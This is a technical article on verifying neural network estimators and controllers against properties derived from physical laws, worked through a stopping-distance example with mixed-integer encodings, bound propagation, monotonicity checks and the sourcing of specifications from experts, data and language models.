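# Physical laws and domain knowledge as sources of verifiable neural network properties

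## Learned estimators and controllers, and what a verifier can prove about them

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from a given set, including inputs nobody tried. It matters most where a network's output feeds into something physical, such as an aircraft's brakes or a car's steering. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of programming them with rules, so the networks have no written specification. But the physical system around the network obeys known laws, which restrict what a correct output can be. For example, a faster car needs more road to stop, so a network that estimates stopping distance should give a larger number for a higher speed. A verifier is a program that either proves such a statement about a network or looks for an input that violates it.

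An *estimator* is a network that outputs a physical quantity. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes three estimators from Collins Aerospace that take a series of sensor readings and output the remaining useful life of an aircraft component. A *controller* is a network that outputs an action, such as a turn or an acceleration.

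### Why engineers replace equations with networks

Aerospace engineers usually have equations for these jobs already, but often can't run them on board. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports that the models Airbus engineers have qualified need a lot of memory, computing power and computing time. A *surrogate* is a network that replaces a trusted physical model or simulator (the *reference model*) that is too slow or too large to run on board. A surrogate can also be an *estimator* or a *controller*, since those terms describe what a network outputs and *surrogate* describes where it came from.

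*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) replaces a heavy simulation code with a much smaller surrogate. The code turns six flight conditions into one number, which the aircraft compares with a threshold before it launches an action. The surrogate consists of 17,088 stored numbers, which take up less than 70 kilobytes at four bytes each.

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-known controller of this sort. Its designers scored five advisories (no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side) in millions of encounter situations, which produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the table by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) put the practical target for older certified hardware at under 120 MB and trained a network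 to reproduce the table in 2.4 MB. Decision trees, the best conventional alternative they found, gave a different advisory from the table in over 6% of situations even at sizes near 100 MB. In simulated encounters, the network outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, apparently because it smoothed out artifacts of the table's coarse grid.

Sometimes an equation is correct but one of its inputs is missing. The grip between tire and runway depends on the condition of the surface, which the aircraft's computer may not know at touchdown. In *Tire-road friction estimation and uncertainty assessment to improve electric aircraft braking system*, Crocetti, Costante and colleagues (2022) trained an estimator to infer the best available friction coefficient from recent measurements of wheel slip and friction, and tested it in simulated landings on unknown surfaces.

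### The running example: stopping distance

A vehicle moving at speed v covers v·t metres during a reaction time t, before the brakes act. After that, friction has to absorb the kinetic energy ½mv². The friction force is μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration of gravity, so the braking phase takes a distance s with μmg·s = ½mv². The mass cancels, and the total is

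d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

With t = 1 s, g = 9.8 m/s², and round illustrative values for friction, the formula gives these distances:

| Speed | Dry road (μ = 0.7) | Wet road (μ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 49.2 m | 71.0 m |
| 30 m/s | 95.6 m | 144.8 m |

A formula this short doesn't need a network. A qualified braking model for an airliner may need one, but estimation errors carry the same kinds of risk in both cases. If the estimate is too high, the vehicle brakes early or the pilot rejects a runway that would have been long enough. An estimate that is too low means the vehicle needs more room than the network predicted, which is the *hazard* here, meaning a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm. Ducoffe likewise treats overestimating braking distance as the safe error for aircraft.

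### Properties, counterexamples and verdicts

A *property* has the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes this for a network f as x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y, where X is the input set and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For example, a property might require the estimated stopping distance to be at least 49.2 m at every speed from 20 to 30 m/s, since a vehicle needs that much on a dry road even at 20 m/s. Testing can't prove that this property holds, because the interval contains infinitely many speeds, but it can refute the property by finding a *counterexample*, an input that violates it, such as a speed for which the estimate is 48 m.

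Some properties, such as "more speed means more distance", compare the network's outputs for two different inputs. Verifiers can check these by placing two copies of the network in one problem, as described in "How monotonicity is checked or built in".

Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. A *complete* verifier never answers "unknown", and every violation it reports is real. Safety depends on soundness, because an unsound verifier can certify a network that fails. A sound but incomplete verifier will leave some true properties unproved, which is only inconvenient.

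All of this concerns one run of the network at a time. In use, a controller's action moves the vehicle, which changes the network's next input, forming a *closed loop*. Sasaki (2026) makes the same distinction between two verification contests, with VNN-COMP covering the network on its own and a separate contest covering moving systems that contain networks.

### Exact search and fast bounds

Most verifiers were built for networks of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: max(x, 0). The whole network is therefore a patchwork of linear pieces. Here is a toy estimator of dry-road stopping distance with two such units:

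N(v) = 5·max(v, 0) + max(25 − v, 0) − 54

It outputs 51 m at 20 m/s, 71 m at 25 m/s and 96 m at 30 m/s, slightly above the true distances. Does it satisfy the property that the output is at least 49.2 m at every speed from 20 to 30 m/s?

One way to find out is exact search by *mixed-integer programming*, which optimizes a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables may only be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, begin by bounding the input x of every unit between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The first unit of the toy network always receives a positive speed, so it simply passes the speed on. They call such a unit stable, and it costs nothing. The second unit is unstable, because 25 − v runs from −5 to 5. For an unstable unit they introduce a variable a that is 1 when the unit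 is on and 0 when it is off, and they replace y = max(x, 0) with four inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. With the unit on, the toy network reduces to 4v − 29, whose smallest value is 51, at 20 m/s. With the unit off it is 5v − 54, whose smallest value is 71, at 25 m/s. Both exceed 49.2, so the property holds. If the required minimum were 71.0 m, the wet-road distance at 20 m/s, the same search would return v = 20 as a counterexample. (The toy network has no input for friction, so a driver who relied on it in the rain would come up 20 m short.)

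With n unstable units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one, and Tjeng and colleagues handled image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs. But they checked tiny neighbourhoods around single images, where a large fraction of the units were stable. A physical property often has to hold over the whole *operating domain*, the full set of inputs and conditions the network is meant to handle, and a wider input set tends to leave more units unstable.

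*Bound propagation* avoids the combinations. In the simplest version, the verifier pushes intervals through the network layer by layer. For speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, the first unit outputs something between 20 and 30 and the second something between 0 and 5, so the network's output is at least 5·20 + 0 − 54 = 46. That is below 49.2, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The bound of 46 combines a speed of 20 in one unit with a speed of 25 or more in the other, which can't happen. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) call this a false alarm in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*.

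One remedy is a tighter bound. Since max(25 − v, 0) is never less than 25 − v, replacing the unit with that straight line gives N(v) ≥ 4v − 29 ≥ 51, which is enough to prove the property. Modern tools propagate linear bounds like this instead of plain intervals. The other remedy is to split the problem. From 25 to 30 m/s the interval method gives a minimum of 71, which proves the property for that half. The slower half still gives 46, which is too low, so the verifier halves it again, and after three rounds of halving the lowest bound left is 49.75. This is *branch-and-bound*. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the general version, in which the verifier splits either the input set or an unstable unit into its on and off cases, and stops when it has proved every piece or found a counterexample in one. In a small worked example by Zhang and colleagues, the first three alarms were false, and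 two rounds of splitting then led to a real counterexample.

How much time the fast methods save depends on the network. Ducoffe reports a robustness check of an ACAS Xu network that covered the input space with 304,000 boxes. An incomplete method proved the network robust on 74% of the boxes in 15 minutes, while the complete check took 198 hours. For a network trained to resist small input changes, the incomplete method took 7 minutes and the complete check took 4 hours 20 minutes.

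In practice, every check has a time limit. A *timeout* means the verifier reached that limit without proving the property or finding a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The original checks of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP 2025 allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu check. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors.

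Even a sound verifier's proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that most tools state properties in exact real arithmetic, whereas networks compute with rounded floating-point numbers. Kaulen and colleagues saw the effect of this when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding is unlikely to be the main worry for a braking distance with metres to spare, but it could more easily break a property that holds with no margin.

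### Why robustness came first

Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, trace the earliest automated checks to a 2010 method for proving that a network's output stays within a fixed interval, a property similar to a physical limit. The method handled networks of a few dozen units. Interest grew after 2014, when researchers found that tiny changes to a correctly classified image could alter a network's answer. Most work since then has been on *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same classification for every input within a small distance ε of a given input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still describes this as the specification that most verification research considers.

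Robustness was a practical property to verify because anyone can specify it without knowing what the network is for. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, attributes its popularity to this generality and to the notorious fragility of neural networks. We have no mathematical definition of a cat in a photograph to verify a network against, but a speck of noise shouldn't change the label, whatever the right label is. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that this requirement alone yields a formal specification.

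The same generality is a weakness for an estimator. A network that predicts a stopping distance of 30 m for every speed and every road is perfectly robust, but a car travelling at 30 m/s on a wet road would stop nearly 115 m past the predicted point. To rule out that network, the specification has to include a fact about braking.

Domain knowledge of this kind has produced properties for other networks too. If an intruder approaches from the left, a collision avoidance controller should turn the aircraft right. A network that predicts a pendulum's motion shouldn't predict that the pendulum gains energy (see "Conservation and loss of energy"). In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) think future regulations could require formal verification of properties of the "more speed, more distance" type, and they use a braking distance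 network as their test case.

Albarghouthi considers specification harder than verification. He remarks that writing the ACAS Xu properties took someone who understood collision avoidance, and that even an expert might not cover every corner case. The stopping distance formula is an easy place to start because it shows directly that d rises with speed, falls as friction improves, and never drops below v·t.

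## Turning a physical law into a property of a network

A physical law relates quantities in the world, but a verifier only handles a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Translating the law into a property of those inputs and outputs takes a series of small decisions, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### From the formula to a statement about the network

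"A faster car needs more road to stop" follows from the stopping distance formula, d = v·t + v²/(2μg). But the formula depends on conditions that don't appear in it: the road is level, friction stays constant during the stop, the brakes can use all the available grip, and air resistance is small enough to ignore. The engineer should write these conditions down alongside the law, because the property may not hold when any of them is false.

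Each symbol then has to match an input or output of the network, including its units. Suppose a stopping-distance estimator takes speed in km/h, and an engineer thinking in m/s requires an estimate of at least 49.2 m at speeds from 20 to 30. At 20 km/h a car on a dry road stops in about 8 m, so the verifier will find a counterexample even if the network is accurate. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want the interface between a network and the rest of the system to state units and coordinate systems explicitly.

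Networks also tend to receive rescaled inputs (speeds of 20 to 30 m/s might become numbers from −1 to 1), and the property needs the same rescaling. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) automated this kind of translation in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. Without such automation, engineers often have to write properties in something close to VNN-LIB, a low-level verifier format whose only variables are the network's inputs and outputs.

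The claim about speed also holds only if friction and reaction time stay fixed while speed rises. At 25 m/s on the dry road a car stops in 70.6 m, slightly less than the 71.0 m it needs at 20 m/s on the wet one. The engineer also has to bound the operating domain, for example to speeds from 20 to 30 m/s and friction from 0.4 to 0.7, with a reaction time of 1 s. A wider domain makes the proof more useful, but it is harder to verify and more likely to include conditions under which the law fails.

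For an estimator f, the property now reads as follows: for every friction μ in the domain and every pair of speeds v ≤ v′,

f(v′, μ) ≥ f(v, μ) − ε

This compares two runs of the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a revision of the format, lets a single property refer to several runs.

The tolerance ε allows drops too small to matter, such as 0.1 m. How far the estimate can drop in total depends on which pairs of speeds the property covers. If it covers every pair in the domain, the estimate can never drop by more than 0.1 m from one speed to a higher one. If it covers only speeds that are 0.1 m/s apart, the estimate could drop by 0.1 m at each of the hundred steps from 20 to 30 m/s and end up 10 m lower without violating the property.

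Finally, the engineer records the hazard that the property is meant to help prevent. In this example the hazard is an overrun, because a fast vehicle will start braking too late if the estimate doesn't grow with speed. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes a tool for keeping such records, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which stores requirements in structured English. Every entry must name a component and its required response, and can add the condition, the timing, a probability and the modes of operation in which the requirement applies. Engineers can file a requirement under a parent, but FRET treats that link as purely organisational. The link between a network's property and a hazard should be read the same way, because an estimator whose every answer is 20 m too low satisfies the property above and still causes overruns. Somebody therefore has to argue separately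 that the property addresses the hazard. Regulators ask for this traceability, as "How much of a hazard such properties cover" explains.

### Which feature of a law gives which form

| Feature of the law | Form of property | What the stopping distance formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| A derivative keeps the same sign | Monotonicity | d rises with speed and falls with friction |
| A transformation leaves a quantity unchanged | Symmetry | d is the same for every mass |
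| The terms of a balance must add up | Conservation law | Nothing useful for d alone |
| A parameter has extreme values | Output range | d lies between 49.2 and 144.8 m in the domain above |

For monotonicity, differentiate the formula:

∂d/∂v = t + v/(μg)  and  ∂d/∂μ = −v²/(2μ²g)

For a moving car, the first expression is always positive and the second is always negative. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) defines monotonicity through these signs and notes that second derivatives give convexity in the same way. The second derivative of d with respect to speed is 1/(μg), which is positive, so each additional m/s adds more to d than the one before, and this is a further property to check. A ReLU network has no derivative at its corners, so the form that compares two inputs is usually more convenient.

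Monotonicity alone is a weak requirement. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) points out that a function that ignores an input is both non-decreasing and non-increasing in it. So the estimator that always answers 30 m is monotone as well as robust. We can rule it out by requiring the estimate to increase with speed at least as fast as the law's smallest slope in the domain. That slope is 1 + 20/(0.7·9.8), or about 3.9 m per m/s, at 20 m/s on the dry road. The toy estimator from the previous section has slopes of 4 and 5, so it passes.

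Because mass cancels out of the formula, an estimator with mass among its inputs should return the same distance whatever the mass. This symmetry holds only while the friction force is proportional to the full weight, so it doesn't apply to an airliner whose wings still bear part of the load after touchdown. The formula also has a less obvious scaling symmetry. If speed and reaction time both increase by half, each term grows by a factor of 2.25, and so does the total. The formula has no mirror symmetry to test, because nothing in it distinguishes left from right.

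Conservation is where the example runs out. The formula began as an energy balance, but the estimator outputs a distance, and putting that distance back into the balance just returns the whole formula. An engineer who trusted it exactly could use it instead of the network. A network that predicts the car's speed after Δs metres of braking would be a better candidate, since its output v₂ has to satisfy

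v₂² = v₁² − 2μg·Δs

For example, a car starting at 30 m/s on the dry road should slow to 25.0 m/s after 20 m. If the friction is uncertain, the weaker inequality v₂ ≤ v₁ still holds, because braking only removes energy. The squared speeds complicate verification, since most verifiers are designed for linear conditions on the output. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) extended verification to a broader class of conditions, with conservation of energy as one of its three examples.

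The limits of the parameters determine the output range. With unlimited friction, braking takes no distance, so d ≥ v·t. Real tyres have limited friction, which makes the bound tighter. Since d increases with speed and decreases with friction, its extremes lie at corners of the domain. The minimum is 49.2 m at 20 m/s on the dry road, and the maximum is 144.8 m at 30 m/s on the wet one. Bounds that depend on the input are tighter still. For example, an estimate of 50 m falls inside the fixed range, but at 30 m/s the distance can't be less than 95.6 m.

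### Laws, judgements and rules

The energy balance has no exceptions as long as its conditions hold, but many properties start from weaker knowledge. In *Monotonic Neural Network*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) modelled the power use of a data centre's cooling plant. For the pumps, they had a cubic formula that gives power from running frequency, so they fitted its four coefficients instead of training a network. For the chiller, they trained a network and required its predicted power to fall when the cooling tower's fan speeds up. A network trained without this requirement had violated it. They based the requirement on the plant's operating logic, which is sound engineering knowledge but describes a kind of machine and could fail for an unusual installation.

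An expert's ranking of brake states from normal to worst is a similar kind of judgement (see "Monotonicity in aircraft braking, engine wear and wildfire detection"). Design rules are different because people decide them. Polo-Molina and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model shouldn't make a loan less likely when the applicant's credit history improves. No measurement could refute this rule, but it can have exceptions, and whoever made it can change it.

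Judgements, unlike decisions, can be false, and data can be evidence against them. Kriuk took textbook rules about wildfires, such as that severity shouldn't fall as temperature rises or increase with humidity, and compared them with a model trained on 26,681 records. Without constraints, the model went against the textbook direction in 48–49% of the small input changes that noticeably moved its score, which is about the rate expected by chance.

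Kriuk then compared the accuracy lost by enforcing the rules with the accuracy lost by deleting the weather inputs. In principle, enforcement can't reduce accuracy more than deletion does, because a model that doesn't use the weather satisfies every monotone rule about it. If the two losses are close, the rule is removing most of the input's predictive value, which Kriuk treats as evidence against the rule. The loss from enforcement was 82% of the loss from deletion for a model without fire locations, and 37% for a model with them.

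This suggests that the textbook rule, which holds when all other factors are fixed, is a poor property for a network that doesn't receive all those factors as inputs. I don't think it refutes fire physics, because recorded severity also depends on things like vegetation and firefighting, which may vary along with the weather.

### Where derivations go wrong

Heavier aircraft need more runway, even though mass cancels out of the formula for braking distance, v²/(2μg). The wings have to carry the weight during the approach, so landing speed grows with the square root of the mass, and braking distance grows in proportion to the mass. Because mass affects braking distance only through speed, the law does not justify requiring a network's estimate to rise with mass when speed is a separate input and is held fixed. The same mistake was possible with the cooling plant, where a faster fan saves power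 by cooling the water that reaches the chiller. Ma and colleagues left the water temperatures out of the inputs because those temperatures depend on their own past values, not to avoid this mistake. If they had included the temperatures and held them fixed, the fan rule would not have been justified.

A domain defined by intervals can also cause trouble because it contains every combination of their values, including inputs that never occur. If the inputs include a road temperature from −20 to 40 °C and an ice indicator, the domain includes sheet ice at 40 °C, and a verifier may well return a counterexample there. The usual remedy is to add a constraint on the input set. This is easy for temperatures but not for camera images, since nobody has a formula for "this image contains a stop sign". *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a second network that recognises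 stop signs, so that the property applies to the images in which that network detects one. The proof then depends on the second network's accuracy, and the paper recommends training that network on different data to avoid systematic errors.

A law can also stop holding past a threshold. On standing water, a fast enough car starts to *aquaplane*, which means its tyres ride up on a film of water and lose most of their grip. Say friction is 0.05 above 25 m/s and 0.4 below it (illustrative values again). From 30 m/s, the car covers 30 m before the brakes act, about 281 m while it slows to 25 m/s, and another 80 m before it stops. The total is about 390 m, far above the upper limit of 144.8 m derived above. A verifier would report this correct estimate as a violation, and retraining the network to respect the limit would make it dangerously underestimate stopping distances. Stopping distance still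 increases with speed, because aquaplaning only lengthens a faster car's stop. The engineer can therefore keep the monotonicity property for the whole domain, but has to derive separate output ranges for each side of the threshold.

Controllers pose a further problem because the correct action can reverse as conditions change. If an engine fails early in an airliner's take-off run, the crew brakes. Above a certain decision speed, too little runway remains to stop, so the crew continues the take-off. Stopping distance rises smoothly with speed, but the correct braking command drops to zero at the decision speed. A correct controller would therefore violate the property "the faster the aircraft, the harder it brakes", even though that property seems to follow from physics.

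Driving rules have similar gaps. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn traffic rules into expected changes of behaviour, such as "if a 50 km/h sign appears, the car should slow down". An expert reviewer objected that a car already below the limit has no reason to slow down. Another generated rule had the car keep its current speed at a green light, which is wrong for a stationary car. *AutoMT* avoids this by applying each rule only to scenes that suit it. The equivalent for a verifier is to include the car's current speed in the condition on the inputs.

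### Who proposes the properties

Domain experts traditionally write these properties by hand. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared handwritten properties with ones that a program extracted from data. The task was to predict a mobile network's next throughput from the last four readings. The experts' rules were that a steady rise or fall continues and that a stable value stays stable. AutoSpec instead fits a decision tree to the data to divide the inputs into boxes, then gives each box an interval of expected outputs. A simpler baseline cuts the inputs into a uniform grid. In the results below, precision is the share of covered data points whose true value satisfied the property, and recall is roughly the share of points that any property covered.

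| Source of the properties | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.62% | 38.86% |
| AutoSpec | 71.89% | 99.97% |
| Uniform grid | 77.60% | 99.48% |

The experts' rules were more often right but didn't cover most of the data, and the experts couldn't write any rules for two other tasks, which had 78 and 4,096 inputs. However, AutoSpec's properties were violated by 28% of the true readings they covered, so a network that predicted reality perfectly would violate them too. The properties are therefore useful for finding oddities (one check found a network that predicted a sharp fall after a steady rise) but unsuitable as safety requirements.

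Where a trusted algorithm exists, it is a better source of properties than raw data. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives properties from the common behaviour of reference algorithms and uses them to find previously unknown faults in networks for video streaming and congestion control. A surrogate network always has such an algorithm, namely its reference model.

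Since 2025 several groups have asked language models to extract properties from written requirements. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin. In 46 cases (79.31%) the model's properties were logically equivalent to ones that people had written. In one of the other cases, an airspeed monitor, the model left out the assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero, which the human team had added even though it wasn't in the document. Four of the requirements concerned a small neural network. The model formalised all four, but neither the study's verifier nor two conventional tools could prove or refute any of them.

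Liang and colleagues had three experts review the properties drawn from 110 German and Californian traffic rules. The experts agreed with 93.3% of the German properties and 94.4% of the Californian ones. It is less clear whether a violation means danger. When 15 licensed drivers judged whether a driving network had reacted reasonably in 118 pairs of scenes, their judgments matched the result of the property check 66.2% of the time.

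*Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to working with physical laws. Its language-model agents read the specification of a marine engine's oil cooler and proposed relations between inputs and outputs. One was that the oil should eventually get hotter if the engine load rises while the cooling water's temperature and flow and the target oil temperature stay fixed. A domain expert found the relations meaningful, but over ten runs with identical settings they covered between 35% and 82% of the requirements, averaging 60.47%. Of the resulting tests, 25.9% failed on a simulation that the researchers took to be correct, partly because of badly chosen tolerances.

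Here too, researchers have proposed more properties than they have proved. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) checks control code written by a language model against 11 formal requirements. A solver proved that the code meets the three safety requirements for all valid inputs. Randomised tests covered the other eight, including monotonicity.

Zheng and colleagues recommend treating anything a language model proposes as a candidate, and checking its types, whether it is satisfiable, whether it traces back to a system requirement, and whether it agrees with observed behaviour. A type check that includes units would catch the km/h mistake. For a surrogate, a quick test that needs no verifier is to sample the reference model and see whether it satisfies the property. If it doesn't, either the property or the reference model is wrong. The test can't find an error that both share,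 though. For example, a braking model that leaves out aquaplaning will satisfy the property that no car needs more than 144.8 m to stop, even if an aquaplaning car would need more.

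## How monotonicity is checked or built in

An engineer who wants a network's estimate of stopping distance to increase with speed can train an ordinary network and check it afterwards, or choose a structure that makes violations impossible. The choice affects the network's accuracy and how much remains to be proved, and researchers disagree about which option is better.

### One input, several inputs, ordered categories

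Monotonicity in one input v is the property from the previous section with the tolerance set to zero. If v ≤ v′ and all other inputs stay the same, then f(v′) ≥ f(v). Higher friction μ reduces the distance needed, so the simplest fix is to use −μ as the input, which makes the distance increase with the input.

When the estimator has several inputs, x ⪯ x′ means that x′ is at least as demanding as x in every respect, so its speed is at least as high and its friction is no higher. The estimator is monotone if x ⪯ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). Many pairs have no order. For example, driving at 30 m/s on a dry road is more demanding in speed than driving at 20 m/s on a wet road but less demanding in friction, so monotonicity doesn't restrict how the two estimates compare.

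If the operating domain is a box of intervals, the verifier can check each input separately, because any move from x to x′ can be split into a rise in speed followed by a loss of grip. If a constraint excludes some combinations of inputs, the point between those two steps may lie outside the domain, and the verifier has to vary the inputs together.

Some inputs are categories instead of numbers. Vidot (2022), in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis written with Airbus, ranks the modes of an aircraft brake from best to worst as normal, altered, emergency, burst and released. One state of a four-brake aircraft is worse than another if at least one brake is in a worse mode and none is in a better one. This order is also partial, since one burst brake is neither better nor worse than two altered ones. The property requires that the estimated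 braking distance never fall when the brakes get worse and all other inputs stay the same.

### Why this is harder than local robustness

Checking monotonicity means comparing the network's outputs for every ordered pair of inputs in the operating domain, where both outputs can vary. This differs from a local robustness check, which compares the outputs near one input with a single known answer.

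In theory the two problems are equally hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies both as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proved this for monotonicity. Anyone can quickly confirm a violation once it is found, but no known method proves the absence of violations in polynomial time for every network.

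Wurm's proof turns a logic formula into a network g that outputs 0 everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula and reaches 1 somewhere otherwise. A second network computes max(g(z) − t, 0) for t between 0 and 1. Wherever g is positive, this output falls as t rises from 0, so the second network is non-decreasing in t only if the formula has no solution. A fast monotonicity checker for all networks would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a logic formula has a solution.

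In practice, monotonicity is usually harder to check. The wide operating domain leaves more units unstable, and comparing two outputs requires two copies of the network. This doubles the number of unstable units from n to 2n and raises the maximum number of on–off combinations from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ.

### The two-copy encoding

Vidot gives a solver two copies of the network h and asks for inputs x₁ and x₂ that satisfy all of these conditions:

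- x₁ ⪯ x₂ in the inputs that the property concerns
- x₁ = x₂ in all other inputs
- h(x₁) ≥ h(x₂) + ε

A mixed-integer solver checks the conditions, with each ReLU in each copy encoded by the four inequalities described in "Exact search and fast bounds". Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the output never drops by ε or more. Without the small positive ε, any pair with equal outputs, such as an input paired with itself, would count as a violation.

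Here is a two-unit estimator of dry-road stopping distance with a fault near the top of its range:

M(v) = 5·max(v, 0) − 7·max(v − 28, 0) − 49

It outputs 51 m at 20 m/s and 91 m at 28 m/s, slightly above the true distances of 49.2 and 85.1 m. To check it from 20 to 30 m/s, place two copies side by side with v₁ ≤ v₂. The first unit is always on. The second is on above 28 m/s, which leaves four cases:

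| Second unit in copy 1 | Second unit in copy 2 | M(v₁) − M(v₂) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 5(v₁ − v₂) | 0 |
| Off | On | 5v₁ + 2v₂ − 196 | 4, at v₁ = 28 and v₂ = 30 |
| On | Off | Possible only at v₁ = v₂ = 28 | 0 |
| On | On | 2(v₂ − v₁) | 4, at the same pair |

With ε = 0.1, the solver can return the pair 28 and 30 m/s, where the estimate drops from 91 to 87 m as speed increases. The pair alone doesn't show which estimate is wrong. In this case both are wrong, since the first is 5.9 m too high, which is harmless, and the second is 8.6 m too low.

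Fast bounds need some care with two copies. Take the toy estimator from the first section, N(v) = 5·max(v, 0) + max(25 − v, 0) − 54, which is monotone. Plain intervals put the output of each copy between 46 and 101 m, so they allow a drop of 55 m. The trouble is that intervals carry no record of v₁ ≤ v₂. To rule out a drop of 0.1 m this way, a verifier would have to cut the speed range into more than 500 slices. Bounding the difference between the copies works much better. The second unit's output can differ between them by at most v₂ − v₁, so

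N(v₁) − N(v₂) ≤ −5(v₂ − v₁) + (v₂ − v₁) = −4(v₂ − v₁) ≤ 0

which proves the property in one step.

### The sign of the derivative

A monotonicity check can use just one copy of the network if the inputs are continuous. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, state the standard result that a differentiable function on a convex domain is monotone exactly when none of its partial derivatives is ever negative. For a ReLU network, checking the slope of each linear piece is enough, because the pieces join without jumps.

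The slope of M is 5 − 7a, where a is 1 if the second unit is on and 0 if it is off. The slope is therefore 5 below 28 m/s and −2 above it, so M fails the monotonicity check. The slope of N is 5 − a, which is at least 4, so N passes. In a larger network, a verifier can bound the slope by letting each unstable unit be either on or off. This is fast, but the bound is loose, so a monotone network can fail the check.

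*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) made exact monotonicity checks practical for piecewise-linear networks by using a mixed-integer solver. Until then, engineers had to choose between special structures that guaranteed monotonicity and training methods that only encouraged it. Now they could train an ordinary network and prove afterwards that it was monotonic. Polo-Molina and colleagues object that the solver requires a lot of computation and that the method only covers activation functions such as ReLU.

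The derivative test also doesn't suit discrete inputs, as Vidot points out. Suppose an input b is 0 for normal brakes and 1 for degraded ones, and the estimate is

60 − 10b + 60·max(b − 0.5, 0)

The estimate is correctly higher for degraded brakes (80 m at b = 1) than for normal ones (60 m at b = 0). But the slope is −10 between b = 0 and b = 0.5, so the derivative test reports a violation at brake states that don't exist. A positive slope everywhere would still prove the property, but a negative slope doesn't disprove it. The two-copy encoding avoids this problem because it can restrict b to 0 and 1. It can also handle a change of category that alters several of the network's inputs at once, which no single partial derivative describes.

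### From finitely many points to the whole domain

Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, aren't made of linear pieces, so the mixed-integer encodings don't apply. Wurm shows that checking their monotonicity is at least as hard as a class of problems about polynomial equations, and uses this to explain why existing checkers either handle only piecewise-linear networks or are incomplete. Polo-Molina and colleagues' LipVor algorithm only evaluates the network's derivative at chosen points.

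Let s be the partial derivative that should be positive. If the network is smooth, s can't change arbitrarily fast. Some number L, called a Lipschitz constant, satisfies

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. So if s is positive at a point p, it stays positive everywhere within a distance s(p)/L of p. For example, suppose the slope of a smooth stopping-distance estimator changes by at most 0.5 for each m/s. A slope of 4 at 20 m/s proves the property for 8 m/s on either side, and a slope of 5 at 30 m/s proves it for 10. Two evaluations cover the whole range from 20 to 30 m/s. The method would fail for M, whose slope jumps from 5 to −2 at a single speed, so no finite L exists. ReLU networks in general have this problem.

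With more inputs, it is harder to tell whether the proved regions (balls around each point) leave gaps. LipVor divides the domain into Voronoi cells, each containing everything closer to its own point than to any other. If every ball reaches the farthest corner of its cell, the balls cover the domain and the proof is complete. If some don't, LipVor adds a point at one of the uncovered corners and tries again. It stops early if it finds a point where the slope is below a chosen minimum ε. The network may still be monotonic there, because a slope can be positive and smaller than ε.

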